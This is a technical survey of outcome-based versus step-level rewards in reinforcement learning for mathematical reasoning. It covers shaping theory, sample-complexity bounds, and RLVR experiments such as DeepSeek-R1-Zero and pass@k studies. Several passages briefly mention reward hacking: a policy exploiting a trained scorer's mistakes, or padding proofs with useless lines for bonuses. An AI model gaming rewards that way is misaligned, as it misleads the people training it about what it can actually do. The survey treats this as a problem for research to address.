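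Using Q itself as the reward can fail. Suppose μ chooses equally often between a routine calculation and a clever method. The routine calculation succeeds 80% of the time, whatever μ does next. The clever method succeeds exactly when μ finds a particular substitution, which happens 20% of the time. Overall, μ succeeds 50% of the time.

| Route | Q at each step | Sum of Q | Advantage at each step | Sum of advantages | True success rate |
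|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine calculation | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3, 0 | 0.3 | 80% |
| Clever method with the substitution | 0.2, 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.3, 0.8 | 0.5 | 100% |

Adding up Q counts the early prospects of the routine route twice and so favours the worse route, whereas adding up the advantages ranks the routes correctly. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which the policy that maximises the sum of Q falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the largest possible reward. They classify Math-Shepherd's labels, which give the share of completions that succeed, as estimates of Q. Their objection applies to adding up such labels as rewards, so researchers can still use them to rank finished solutions.

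Estimating advantages requires only repeated completions and a verifier for the result, not human judgement. But the estimates are informative only where μ sometimes succeeds. If μ never finds the substitution, the first step of the clever method has a Q of zero, like any hopeless step. The theorem still holds, because the substitution itself would earn a large advantage if the learner tried it, but until then the step rewards don't guide the learner towards it.

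### Potential-based reward shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave a more general recipe in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. When a step leads from state s to state s′, add the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its ordinary reward. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. It is 1 in the examples here.

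With γ = 1, the bonuses over a whole attempt are

(Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)) + (Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)) + … + (Φ(s_end) − Φ(s_H)) = Φ(s_end) − Φ(s_1).

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If finished attempts have a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s_1) for every attempt at the problem. Shaping therefore shifts all their totals equally and leaves the best policy unchanged. With a discount factor below 1, the intermediate terms still cancel once the discounts are included.

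Other bonuses lack this property. If every valid line of a proof earned 0.01 and a finished proof earned 1, a model could earn more by writing hundreds of valid but useless lines than by finishing. With a potential-based bonus, a detour that returns to an equally promising position earns no net bonus.

The advantages above are a special case of this shaping. In text, adding a given step always leads to the same next state, so if the outcome reward is the only ordinary reward, choosing Φ(s) = V(s) makes each step's shaped reward equal to its advantage. Φ could also be a mathematician's estimate of how promising a partial proof is, or the output of a trained model. A poor estimate can mislead the learner for a while, but it can't make a worse policy optimal.

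Shaping alone doesn't solve the exploration problem for a method like REINFORCE. From step h onwards, the shaped rewards sum to R − Φ(s_h), and Φ(s_h) is fixed before the model chooses that step. Subtracting it therefore doesn't change the average update, although a good potential makes individual updates less noisy. To make a first success more likely, the learner must use the step scores during the search, for example by dropping partial proofs with low potential and continuing those with high potential.

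### Learners that choose their own attempts

Offline data may miss the steps that matter, but a learner that makes its own attempts can search for them. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case, again for totals between 0 and 1. Its bound uses coverability, written C_cov, instead of the coverage of a given dataset. Coverability is the state-action coverage that the best possible dataset would have for all policies under consideration.

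Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of attempts proportional to

C_cov × H³ / ε²,

apart from logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the candidate functions. This is only about H times the cost of a comparable algorithm that sees step rewards.

In each round, the algorithm chooses the most favourable estimates of rewards and values that fit the past data, then tries the policy that is best under them. If the estimates were too favourable, the new results correct them. Each round consists of H attempts. In attempt h, the algorithm follows the new policy for h steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy. Consecutive attempts switch one step apart, so comparing their total rewards helps to isolate the contribution of individual steps.

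The algorithm has to estimate rewards and values together. Chen and colleagues give a two-step example in which a learner that sees only the total reward, and fits the reward function first, can permanently prefer the worse option. The true reward is 0.20 for the first step and then 0.20 for option A or 0.19 for option B. A false reward function assigns 0 to the first step and then 0.38 to A or 0.39 to B. Both functions predict a total of 0.39 for any attempt that ends with B. A learner that happens to adopt the false function prefers B, so it never tries A and never sees the total of 0.40 that would disprove the false function.

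For mathematics, the size of C_cov matters more than the exponent of H. In the 40-step task, C_cov is 2 if a state records only the step number. If a state records everything written so far and the learner must consider every possible attempt, C_cov is 2^40, because even the best dataset has to spread its probability over that many endings. A strong base model helps because most of those attempts are then not worth considering, but the theorem doesn't model this directly.

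Chen and colleagues also prove that outcome rewards can be exponentially worse even when a task has only two steps. The learner first chooses a direction in d-dimensional space from a long list, and one direction v on the list is special. If a is the chosen direction and ⟨a, v⟩ measures how closely it points towards v, the step rewards are

first step: (1 + ⟨a, v⟩ + bonus) / 3
second step: (1 − ⟨a, v⟩) / 3.

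The bonus is zero unless a is exactly v. Each step reward depends on how close a is to v, so a learner that sees the step rewards can home in on v with about d²/ε² attempts. In the total, the two terms with ⟨a, v⟩ cancel, so the average total is 2/3 for every wrong direction, however close to v, and 7/9 for v. A learner that sees only totals has to try the directions more or less one by one, and the number of attempts it needs grows at least exponentially in d (exp(Ω(d))). With 100 dimensions, the list can contain more than 600 million directions, while d² is 10,000.

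This doesn't contradict the positive theorem, because C_cov grows with the length of the list. The clues cancel only because Chen and colleagues designed them to, but a similar problem could arise in mathematics. A failed proof may come very close to working, and a verdict of "wrong" doesn't distinguish it from nonsense. A scorer who could see how close it came would provide information that no amount of computation can extract from the verdict.

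### Sums and all-or-nothing results

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, returned to offline data and measured more exactly how much efficiency a learner loses when it sees only one score per trajectory. In their model each of the H steps earns between 0 and 1, so totals run from 0 to H, and their rates aren't directly comparable with those for totals between 0 and 1.

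When the result is the sum of the step rewards, their algorithm needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts if state-action coverage is constant. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. An earlier lower bound for learning from step rewards is H³/ε². For H = 40 and ε = 2, an error of 2 points out of 40, the formulas give 640,000 and 16,000 attempts, a ratio of 40. Both formulas leave out constants, so the ratio is more meaningful than the counts.

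The extra factor comes from noise. In the hard case used to prove the lower bound, the observed score is always either 0 or H, and only its average equals the true total. Changing one of 40 steps changes the probability of a score of H by only a fortieth of the difference in that step's reward, so the learner needs many attempts to detect the change. In the opening example, 41 attempts were enough because the count was exact.

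The result is very different if success requires every step to be right, so that the final score is the product of step scores that are each 0 or 1. For data from coin flips, Ren and Xie prove that after n attempts the worst-case expected shortfall from the best policy is at least

¼ × (1 − n × 2^(1−H)).

To bring it below 1/8, the learner needs more than 2^(H−2) attempts, which is about 275 billion when H = 40. State-action coverage is still only 2 and the next state is always predictable, so neither coverage nor unpredictability explains the difficulty.

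Ren and Xie introduce a coefficient, κ, that measures how much information the final score loses. It is the worst-case ratio of how much two candidate reward functions differ on individual steps to how much they differ on final scores. In the 40-step task, changing the right answer at one step changes that step's mark in every attempt but changes the final score in only two of the 2^40 possible attempts, so κ is at least 2^39. Ren and Xie show that a polynomial number of attempts is enough when κ and a related coefficient for planning are small, even if the result isn't a sum.

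Better data can also remove the barrier. If the policy that produced the data gets each step right with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, about 1.5% of attempts succeed, and in this task a single success shows the complete solution. The exponential data requirement is thus another consequence of poor coverage of whole solutions. With probability 0.5 per step, credit assignment is impossible because almost no attempt succeeds.

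### Choosing, restarting and adding checkpoints

Ren and Xie's exponential bound applies to offline data, but letting the learner choose its attempts hardly helps in this task. Each failure excludes only one sequence, so even a perfect strategy needs about 550 billion attempts on average. If the scores were sums over steps, the learner could easily test one step at a time by choosing its attempts.

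Restarting from a partial solution helps when few steps remain. If the first 30 steps are right and the learner guesses the other ten, it succeeds about once in 1,024 tries. Several thousand completions can therefore distinguish this beginning from a wrong one, which never leads to success. If only the first ten steps are right, a success takes about a billion completions. The learner also has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a correct 30-step beginning. If someone supplies one as a hint, the learner can start near the end and work backwards.

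Emadi (2026) argues in *The Critical Horizon* that this fading of information is general. If each later step reduces the detectable difference between a good and a bad earlier step by a constant factor, the evidence in the final result about a step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps that follow it. In an illustrative calculation with 10,000 outcomes, results can identify the quality of a step up to about 47 steps before the end when the factor is 0.85, and up to 72 when it is 0.9. Drawing more attempts from the same starting point helps less than drawing independent ones would, because correlated attempts repeat the same information. Emadi argues that Jia and colleagues' theorem does not apply in this setting, because coverage worsens exponentially with length.

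The proposed remedy is to check some intermediate steps, evenly spaced if all steps weaken the evidence equally. In the 40-step task, suppose a checker reports after every tenth step whether all steps so far are right. The learner can then work out ten steps at a time and needs at most 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 attempts. Four checks per attempt eliminate nearly all of the extra attempts needed when only the result is scored, although longer tasks need more checks.

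### How closely a proof resembles the 40-step task

A formal proof has the all-or-nothing property because a proof checker rejects it if any inference is invalid. Ren and Xie make the same comparison for models that score mathematical solutions, which in effect require every step to be correct. Emadi illustrates why the number of correct steps is a poor substitute for this requirement. A 100-step argument with 99% accuracy per step has 99 correct steps on average, but only a 37% chance that all of them are correct. Training for the number of correct steps could therefore produce proofs that are mostly correct but still worthless.

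In other ways, proofs are easier than the 40-step task. Mathematical techniques carry over between problems, while the task's options have no pattern, so solving one instance doesn't help solve another. As with the 50-step problem, self-correction and alternative solutions also make success depend less on a single sequence of choices.

Formal languages also supply some of the missing step scores. Lean can locate an invalid inference without anyone reading the proof. But the step scores in these theorems also reflect whether a step belongs to the solution, as in the 40-step task. A valid step in a proof can lead nowhere, and judging which valid steps are worth taking is much harder than checking validity.

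A more informative final score could replace some of the step scores. If a juror awards marks for partial progress, or a program counts how many of a theorem's required lemmas a model has proved, the final score becomes closer to a sum over steps. The opening example needs 41 attempts when the score counts correct steps, and hundreds of billions when it only reports whether the whole answer is right. This works only if partial marks reflect real progress. The theorems apply whether a mathematician, a program or a trained model awards the marks.

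| Result | Main assumptions | Finding | Implication for mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, fitted step rewards | Offline data; result is a sum; data cover good steps | Attempts needed grow as C_sa × H³/ε² | Final scores can assign credit once good solutions are in the data |
| Jia and colleagues, advantages | Accurate advantage estimates; good coverage | Any policy's advantages preserve the best policy; Q may not | Machines can produce step rewards where some completions succeed |
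| Ng, Harada and Russell, shaping | Bonus is a difference of potentials | Best policy unchanged | Rough judgements of progress can help without changing the goal |
| Chen and colleagues, online learning | Learner chooses attempts; result is a sum; small C_cov | C_cov × H³/ε² attempts | Outcome rewards can guide exploration if many partial solutions count as the same state |
| Chen and colleagues, two-step problem | Clues in the step rewards cancel in the total | exp(Ω(d)) attempts, against about d²/ε² with step rewards | Scores for near misses can be worth exponentially more than verdicts |
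| Ren and Xie, sums | Offline data; constant C_sa | About H⁴/ε² attempts, against a lower bound of H³/ε² with step rewards | Partial-credit totals lose a moderate amount of information |
| Ren and Xie, all steps right | Offline data from coin flips; one correct sequence | On the order of 2^H attempts | Long proofs need good coverage, intermediate checks or partial credit |

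## Measurements of training on final answers alone

The theorems' conclusions depend almost entirely on how often a base model already succeeds, which can only be measured on real models. Since 2025, researchers have trained many models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program computes the reward from the outcome.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the best-known example. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason first and then answer, with tags around each part, but gave it no advice on how to solve problems. The rule-based verifier also checked for the tags. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company avoided trained reward models because the policy may learn to exploit their mistakes during a long training run, a problem called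 reward hacking.

DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems. At the start of training, an average of 15.6% of single attempts were correct. The first version of the paper reported 71.0% after training, and the version in Nature reported 77.9% (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*).

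The starting score matters as much as the final one. If the model began with a 15.6% success rate on every training problem, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a correct answer. Real success rates vary by problem, but a model that starts at this level has plenty of successes to learn from.

During training, the answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly went back over its steps or tried another approach. DeepSeek presented this as behaviour the model had developed by itself. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team responded to peer review by toning down descriptions of the model as humanlike and clarifying what data the model was trained on.

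R1-Zero's training still included human work, both in the pretraining text, which contained many examples of worked reasoning, and in the problem set. The mathematical problems were 26,000 exam and competition questions, from regional contests to international olympiads. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine. R1-Zero is therefore evidence about problems with short, checkable answers, and much weaker evidence about the proofs that make up most of research mathematics.

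By late 2024, web text could also contain the output of earlier reasoning models, and a base model might have learned from it. DeepSeek therefore ran an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first such reasoning model. After about 10,000 training updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. The base model cannot have memorised the 2025 problems, because they did not yet exist when it was released.

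DeepSeek first tried two other small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on the AIME. Their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. DeepSeek concludes that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model, but the success of Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that prior training in mathematics can partly make up for a model's small size.

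DeepSeek also made R1, a version with more human involvement. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more examples the same way, and people checked the results. Further rounds of training followed. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, which is less than one problem in 30 better than R1-Zero. The gain on hard programming problems was much larger, from 17% to 34%, but the extra training also included hundreds of thousands of machine-generated solutions, so it is unknown how much of that gain came from human involvement.

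### What DeepSeek tried and abandoned

DeepSeek also experimented with process reward models, and gives three reasons why they did not work well enough:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be unreliable, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale.
- A trained scorer invites reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the process.

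The company still found such models useful for ranking finished answers and for guiding a search at the time of use, but it reported that in large-scale training their benefits were small compared with the extra computing they required.

Models that predict the final reward from a partial answer have a related problem. A long answer may revise or contradict its earlier steps, so a wrong line halfway through doesn't mean the attempt will fail. This makes step scores harder to define as the model writing the answer gets better at correcting itself.

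The other method DeepSeek abandoned was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's Go programs had used to choose moves. DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into parts so that a search could try several continuations of each part. A second model, the value model, estimated which partial answers were promising. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found.

The number of possible continuations was far larger than in chess. DeepSeek limited how many the search could try from each point, but this could leave it stuck with mediocre solutions. The search also depended on the value model at every step, and DeepSeek could not train that model well enough for the system to keep improving.

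DeepSeek says these failures don't show that either approach is incapable of producing good reasoning models. They count against the claim that outcome rewards cannot work without step-level guidance, because training on outcome rewards alone did better. But DeepSeek did not publish a controlled comparison with human step labels, so its experience is little evidence of how well such labels would have worked if cost had not been a constraint.

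### Why average scores cannot settle the matter

A higher score after training can mean that the model now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. It can also mean that the model has found solutions that were previously out of its reach. Suppose a base model solves 70 of 100 problems with probability 0.1 each and never solves the other 30. Two different training runs could then produce the same average score:

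| Model | Problems it can solve | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70, each with probability 0.1 | 7% | 70% |
| After sharpening | 60 of the same, each with probability 0.5 | 30% | 60% |
| After successful exploration | The same 70 with probability 0.4, and 10 new ones with probability 0.2 | 30% | 80% |

The trained models are indistinguishable at pass@1 but differ by 20 points at pass@256, so it makes sense to look for exploration at large k.

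The test can't prove that a solution was entirely out of reach, however, because "cannot solve" in these studies means "did not solve in k attempts". A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will fail all of 256 attempts about 97% of the time. And since every possible text has some probability, even random typing would succeed with an astronomical number of attempts.

### Base models overtake at large k

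Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to many pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and the same model after RLVR. Most belonged to Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was a Llama model from Meta. For each problem they drew n samples, up to 1,024, counted the number c of correct ones, and estimated

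pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of k samples contains no correct one. With 2 correct samples out of 256, for instance, the estimate of pass@128 is 75%.

The trained models did better at k = 1. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming and in geometry problems with pictures. *DeepSeekMath* had earlier reported something similar for one model.

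Yue and colleagues also listed which AIME 2024 problems each 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once. The base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

In their own training runs they could watch the change happen. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
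|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By step 450, the model could no longer solve about 43 of the test problems that the base model could solve within 256 attempts. Most of that loss came after step 150, when the test score for a single attempt (k = 1) had almost stopped rising while the training score kept climbing. The model seems to be overfitting to its training problems.

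The early results are less clear-cut than the paper's main claim. Of the six training algorithms compared, three produced models that scored slightly higher than the base model at pass@256 on the same test problems, and all six did so on MATH500, an easier benchmark. The differences were about a point, which suggests that short training left the set of solvable problems roughly unchanged.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already find, and that the base model sets the upper bound on what the trained model can solve. They support this by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text's tokens better on average. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model could plausibly have written them.

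This is weaker evidence than the counts of solved problems because it comes from two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. An average over tokens also hides a single very unlikely token, which matters most to exploration. If one decisive token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write that solution.

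They attribute this to pretraining on human text, which makes so large a search possible but also confines it, because attempts that depart from familiar patterns usually turn out to be nonsense and earn no reward. This explanation comes close to the argument for guidance, since it implies that the model does need guidance and gets it before reinforcement learning begins.

One result shows that a machine can also widen the set of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on R1's written solutions, a technique called distillation, beat its base model at every k. DeepSeek had found a similar advantage at k = 1, where a 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 through its own reinforcement learning and 72.6% through distillation from R1. The smaller model needed solutions it had not found itself, and a larger model could provide them.

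### Lucky answers

A large k also gives a model many chances to be right by accident. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the correct answer to about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts at each.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They removed the AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning. This left 18 of 30 problems, and the curves kept their shape. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and for 5 of 6 on the AIME, not counting one unclear case.

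The validity of reasoning is also a matter of degree. One of the base model's successes printed in the paper is on a problem about residents of a town who own various objects. The model first derives a negative number of residents, notices that this is impossible, runs into another contradiction, and finally reaches the correct answer, 73. It makes two addition errors, writing 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905, which cancel when it subtracts. The method is sound, and the example shows that a base model can notice mistakes before any reinforcement learning, but a strict grader would reject the solution because of the addition errors.

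*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought (CoT) and the final answer are correct. On five mathematical benchmarks, the researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, using another language model to check each solution several times. They found that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. Once they excluded such answers, the trained model kept its lead at large K on the AIME problems, though the results differed between benchmarks.

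The two sets of findings are compatible. A base model may produce one valid solution among many that reach the right answer by luck, and one is enough to pass Yue and colleagues' manual check. The new measure gives less credit to the lucky solutions, which lowers the base model's curve. However, it depends on an automatic checker that learned from a DeepSeek reasoning model. Checking each solution several times reduces random errors but would not remove any bias toward the style of reasoning that RLVR produces.

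Correct answers reached by luck can also mislead training. The paper on CoT-Pass@K argues that outcome rewards favour correct reasoning on the training problems, but its argument does not guarantee that this carries over to all other problems. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives an example in which a model that always chooses the right operation earns every reward, while one that always chooses the opposite operation earns a reward half the time. Training leads to the right method if the base model is likely enough to choose the right operation. Otherwise, switching to the right operation at a single step brings no clear advantage, and training settles on the wrong method. A person who read the reasoning could catch this, and so could any other reliable checker of steps.

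### Rewards that contain no information

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) raised the question of whether correct rewards matter at all. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the score.

Random rewards carry no information about which solutions are right, so the gain must come from something the model could already do. That fits the view that RLVR mostly brings out existing ability. But the same rewards often failed to help Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, so the effect may have more to do with Qwen than with reinforcement learning in general.

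Qwen may have already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random rewards, rewards opposite to the correct ones, and rewards for matching a popular wrong answer. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, and the answer could have changed for another reason.

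Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that it considers free of overlap with Qwen's. It argues that random rewards, combined with GRPO's cap on each update, mainly change the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over tokens. A model that puts more probability on the approach it already uses most can score better if that approach is usually right. The paper does not regard random rewards as a substitute for real ones, because the same process can also make a model settle on a poor solution.

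Given these findings, score gains by Qwen models on old benchmarks are unreliable evidence of learning. This affects both sides of the dispute, since Yue and colleagues and the paper that introduced CoT-Pass@K both relied mainly on Qwen models. Qwen2-Math-7B's gain on AIME 2025 is more reliable evidence because those problems were new.

### Longer training

Yue and colleagues' longest GRPO run shown above had 450 steps of 1,024 attempts each, less than a tenth of the attempts in R1-Zero's run. They left open whether larger-scale training could eventually surpass the base model. Increasing the attempts per problem from 8 to 32 raised pass@k slightly, but not above the base model's.

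Nvidia researchers reported a more encouraging result in *ProRL* (2025), short for "prolonged reinforcement learning". They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles. Like DeepSeek, they periodically replaced the reference model. After training, the model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

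The largest gains came on tasks where the starting model was weak, such as unfamiliar logic puzzles. On some mathematical benchmarks, performance at large k stayed level or fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect. *ProRL* shows that the narrowing is not inevitable, and that the range of training problems may matter as much as the number of steps. But because the starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, *ProRL* does not show what long training would do for a model that had seen only ordinary pretraining text.

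### Gains that losses conceal

Pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. If training makes ten problems solvable and fifteen others unsolvable, the total falls by five. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) separated the gains from the losses by tracking individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, both in a set similar to the training problems and in a separate benchmark, but a larger number of others became unsolvable as training went on.

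Part of that movement may be chance. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in another 256 attempts. Some problems would therefore appear to become solvable even without training.

A second experiment in the paper avoids this difficulty. The researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Chance alone would not raise the total number of problems solved. But failing eight times is a mild standard of difficulty, since a model with a 5% success rate on a problem will fail all eight attempts about two times in three. The model probably learned mainly from problems it could already solve occasionally. Ordinary training may lose solutions mainly because it keeps practising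 what the model already does well, and a program can correct that by counting successes.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) is more sceptical, finding that training mostly helped models finish and answer reliably, and rarely let them solve problems they couldn't solve before. Pass@1 depends on the limit on answer length, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. A model that has learned to finish in time will therefore score higher even if its knowledge is unchanged. To account for this, the researchers counted a gain as new knowledge only if the base model had completed all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong.

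With only eight attempts, this test should overcount new knowledge by including some problems that the base model would have solved with more attempts. That makes the finding that such cases are scarce more convincing. The two papers can both be right if ordinary training methods rarely reach new solutions and a different choice of problems reaches more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond its base.

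### When sharpening produces new solutions

The distinction between sharpening and discovery is less clear for problems with many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) trained models only on single operations and tested them on problems that combine several. After this training, the models could solve some combined problems that had been practically unsolvable for them, although they had never practised them.

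The 50-step problem from the earlier sections shows why. A model with a 0.7 probability of getting each step right needs about 56 million attempts on average to solve it. If training on single steps raises that probability to 0.95, the average falls to 13. One could call this change sharpening, because the base model could already do every step. Yet in any practical test at large k, the problem would move from unsolved to solved.

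*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models internally represent errors in arithmetic, and concluded that RLVR changes the final distribution of outputs but leaves those representations largely unchanged. The 50-step problem may help to interpret this result. Solving it requires only changing the probability of each step, so unchanged representations don't rule out new solutions.

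As of late 2026, the evidence supports Yue and colleagues' description of ordinary RLVR better than their claim of a firm upper bound. Standard training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, and long runs can lose some of the rarer ones. Training on harder or more varied problems can extend what a model solves, especially when the solution combines steps the model already knows. There is much less evidence that it helps with solutions that need an idea the base model almost never produces. Most of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest systems.

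None of the studies compared outcome rewards with human feedback on the same hard problems. To surpass the base model, Yue and colleagues propose better exploration strategies, repeated interaction with an environment that responds to the model's attempts, and distillation from a stronger model. All of these could be done without a person judging the model's work.

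## Experiments comparing step-level and final-answer rewards

DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023 had people label the steps of models' solutions and compared those labels with final-answer feedback. Most later experiments replaced the people with programs or other models. Together, the experiments help separate the value of scoring every step from the value of human judgement.

### School word problems

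Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first comprehensive comparison on a natural-language task. They used GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, and a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it in two main ways:

- Final-answer training. The model saw five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 attempts at each training problem. The researchers kept the attempts with the right answer, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle.
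- Imitation of people. The model learned from the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. The researchers call this process-based because it supervises every line, although nobody judged the model's own work.

The trained model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the most common final answer was used as its answer. A second version weighted each solution's vote using an outcome reward model, which learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right.

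| Measure | Final-answer training | Imitation of people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers, plain vote | 23.5% | 22.3% |
| Wrong final answers, weighted vote | 16.6% | 14.8% |
| Flawed reasoning among correct answers, plain vote | 19.8% | 11.4% |
| Flawed reasoning among correct answers, weighted vote | 12.4% | 4.4% |

Final-answer training and imitation produced almost equally good final answers, even though final-answer training used between one and four tokens of human-written text per problem and imitation used hundreds. But final-answer training produced worse reasoning. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still concludes, correctly, that he needs 12 masks for two days.

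The figures for flawed reasoning are rough. Annotators read 200 solutions per model and often disagreed, so the 19.8% figure would fall to 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and rise to 31.7% if it counted when either did.

Uesato and colleagues also collected human feedback in the narrow sense by having annotators mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. They used the resulting 9,856 step labels to train a process reward model. At each step of a solution, they generated 96 candidates for the next line from the policy, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and continued from there. They then trained the policy to imitate the resulting solutions.

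After this training, 12.9% of final answers were wrong, compared with 12.7% after training against an outcome reward model, which used no human step labels. The rates of flawed reasoning were also close, at 3.8% and 3.4% respectively. Both policies had started by imitating human solutions. A policy that started from the five examples in the prompt and trained against an outcome reward model had a flawed reasoning rate of 5.5%, so most of the improvement in reasoning didn't require human step labels or a large set of human solutions.

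The outcome reward models' surprising agreement with human step labels helps to explain this. The models were trained only on whether final answers were right, yet their predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer to check it. They warn that this may be specific to simple mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

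The experiment hardly tests exploration. Before any training, the prompted model already answered about 22% of the problems correctly in a single attempt, so it had many successes to learn from. There were also few human labels, and the scorer trained on them started from the parameters of an outcome reward model, which would make the two scorers more alike.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). The team released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. A model built on GPT-4 wrote the solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one.

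Labellers mostly saw solutions with wrong answers that the current scorer had rated highly, because the scorer must have misjudged at least one step in each. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

The resulting process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score a whole solution. In the main test, the GPT-4 model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and each method chose one answer per problem. Lightman and colleagues report that the process reward model chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, an outcome reward model for 72.4%, and a majority vote for 69.6%. On 234 questions from recent examinations, which the model could not have seen in training, the scores were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%, in the same order.

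The researchers kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and chose not to use reinforcement learning. The study therefore shows that step labels help in choosing a correct solution, but doesn't show that they help a model find one. One problem in the paper asks for the value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which is −√3. The model solved it in about 0.1% of attempts, or about twice in 1,860, and the scorer picked out a correct solution. If the model's success rate had been one in a million, those 1,860 attempts would almost certainly have included no correct solution for the scorer to pick.

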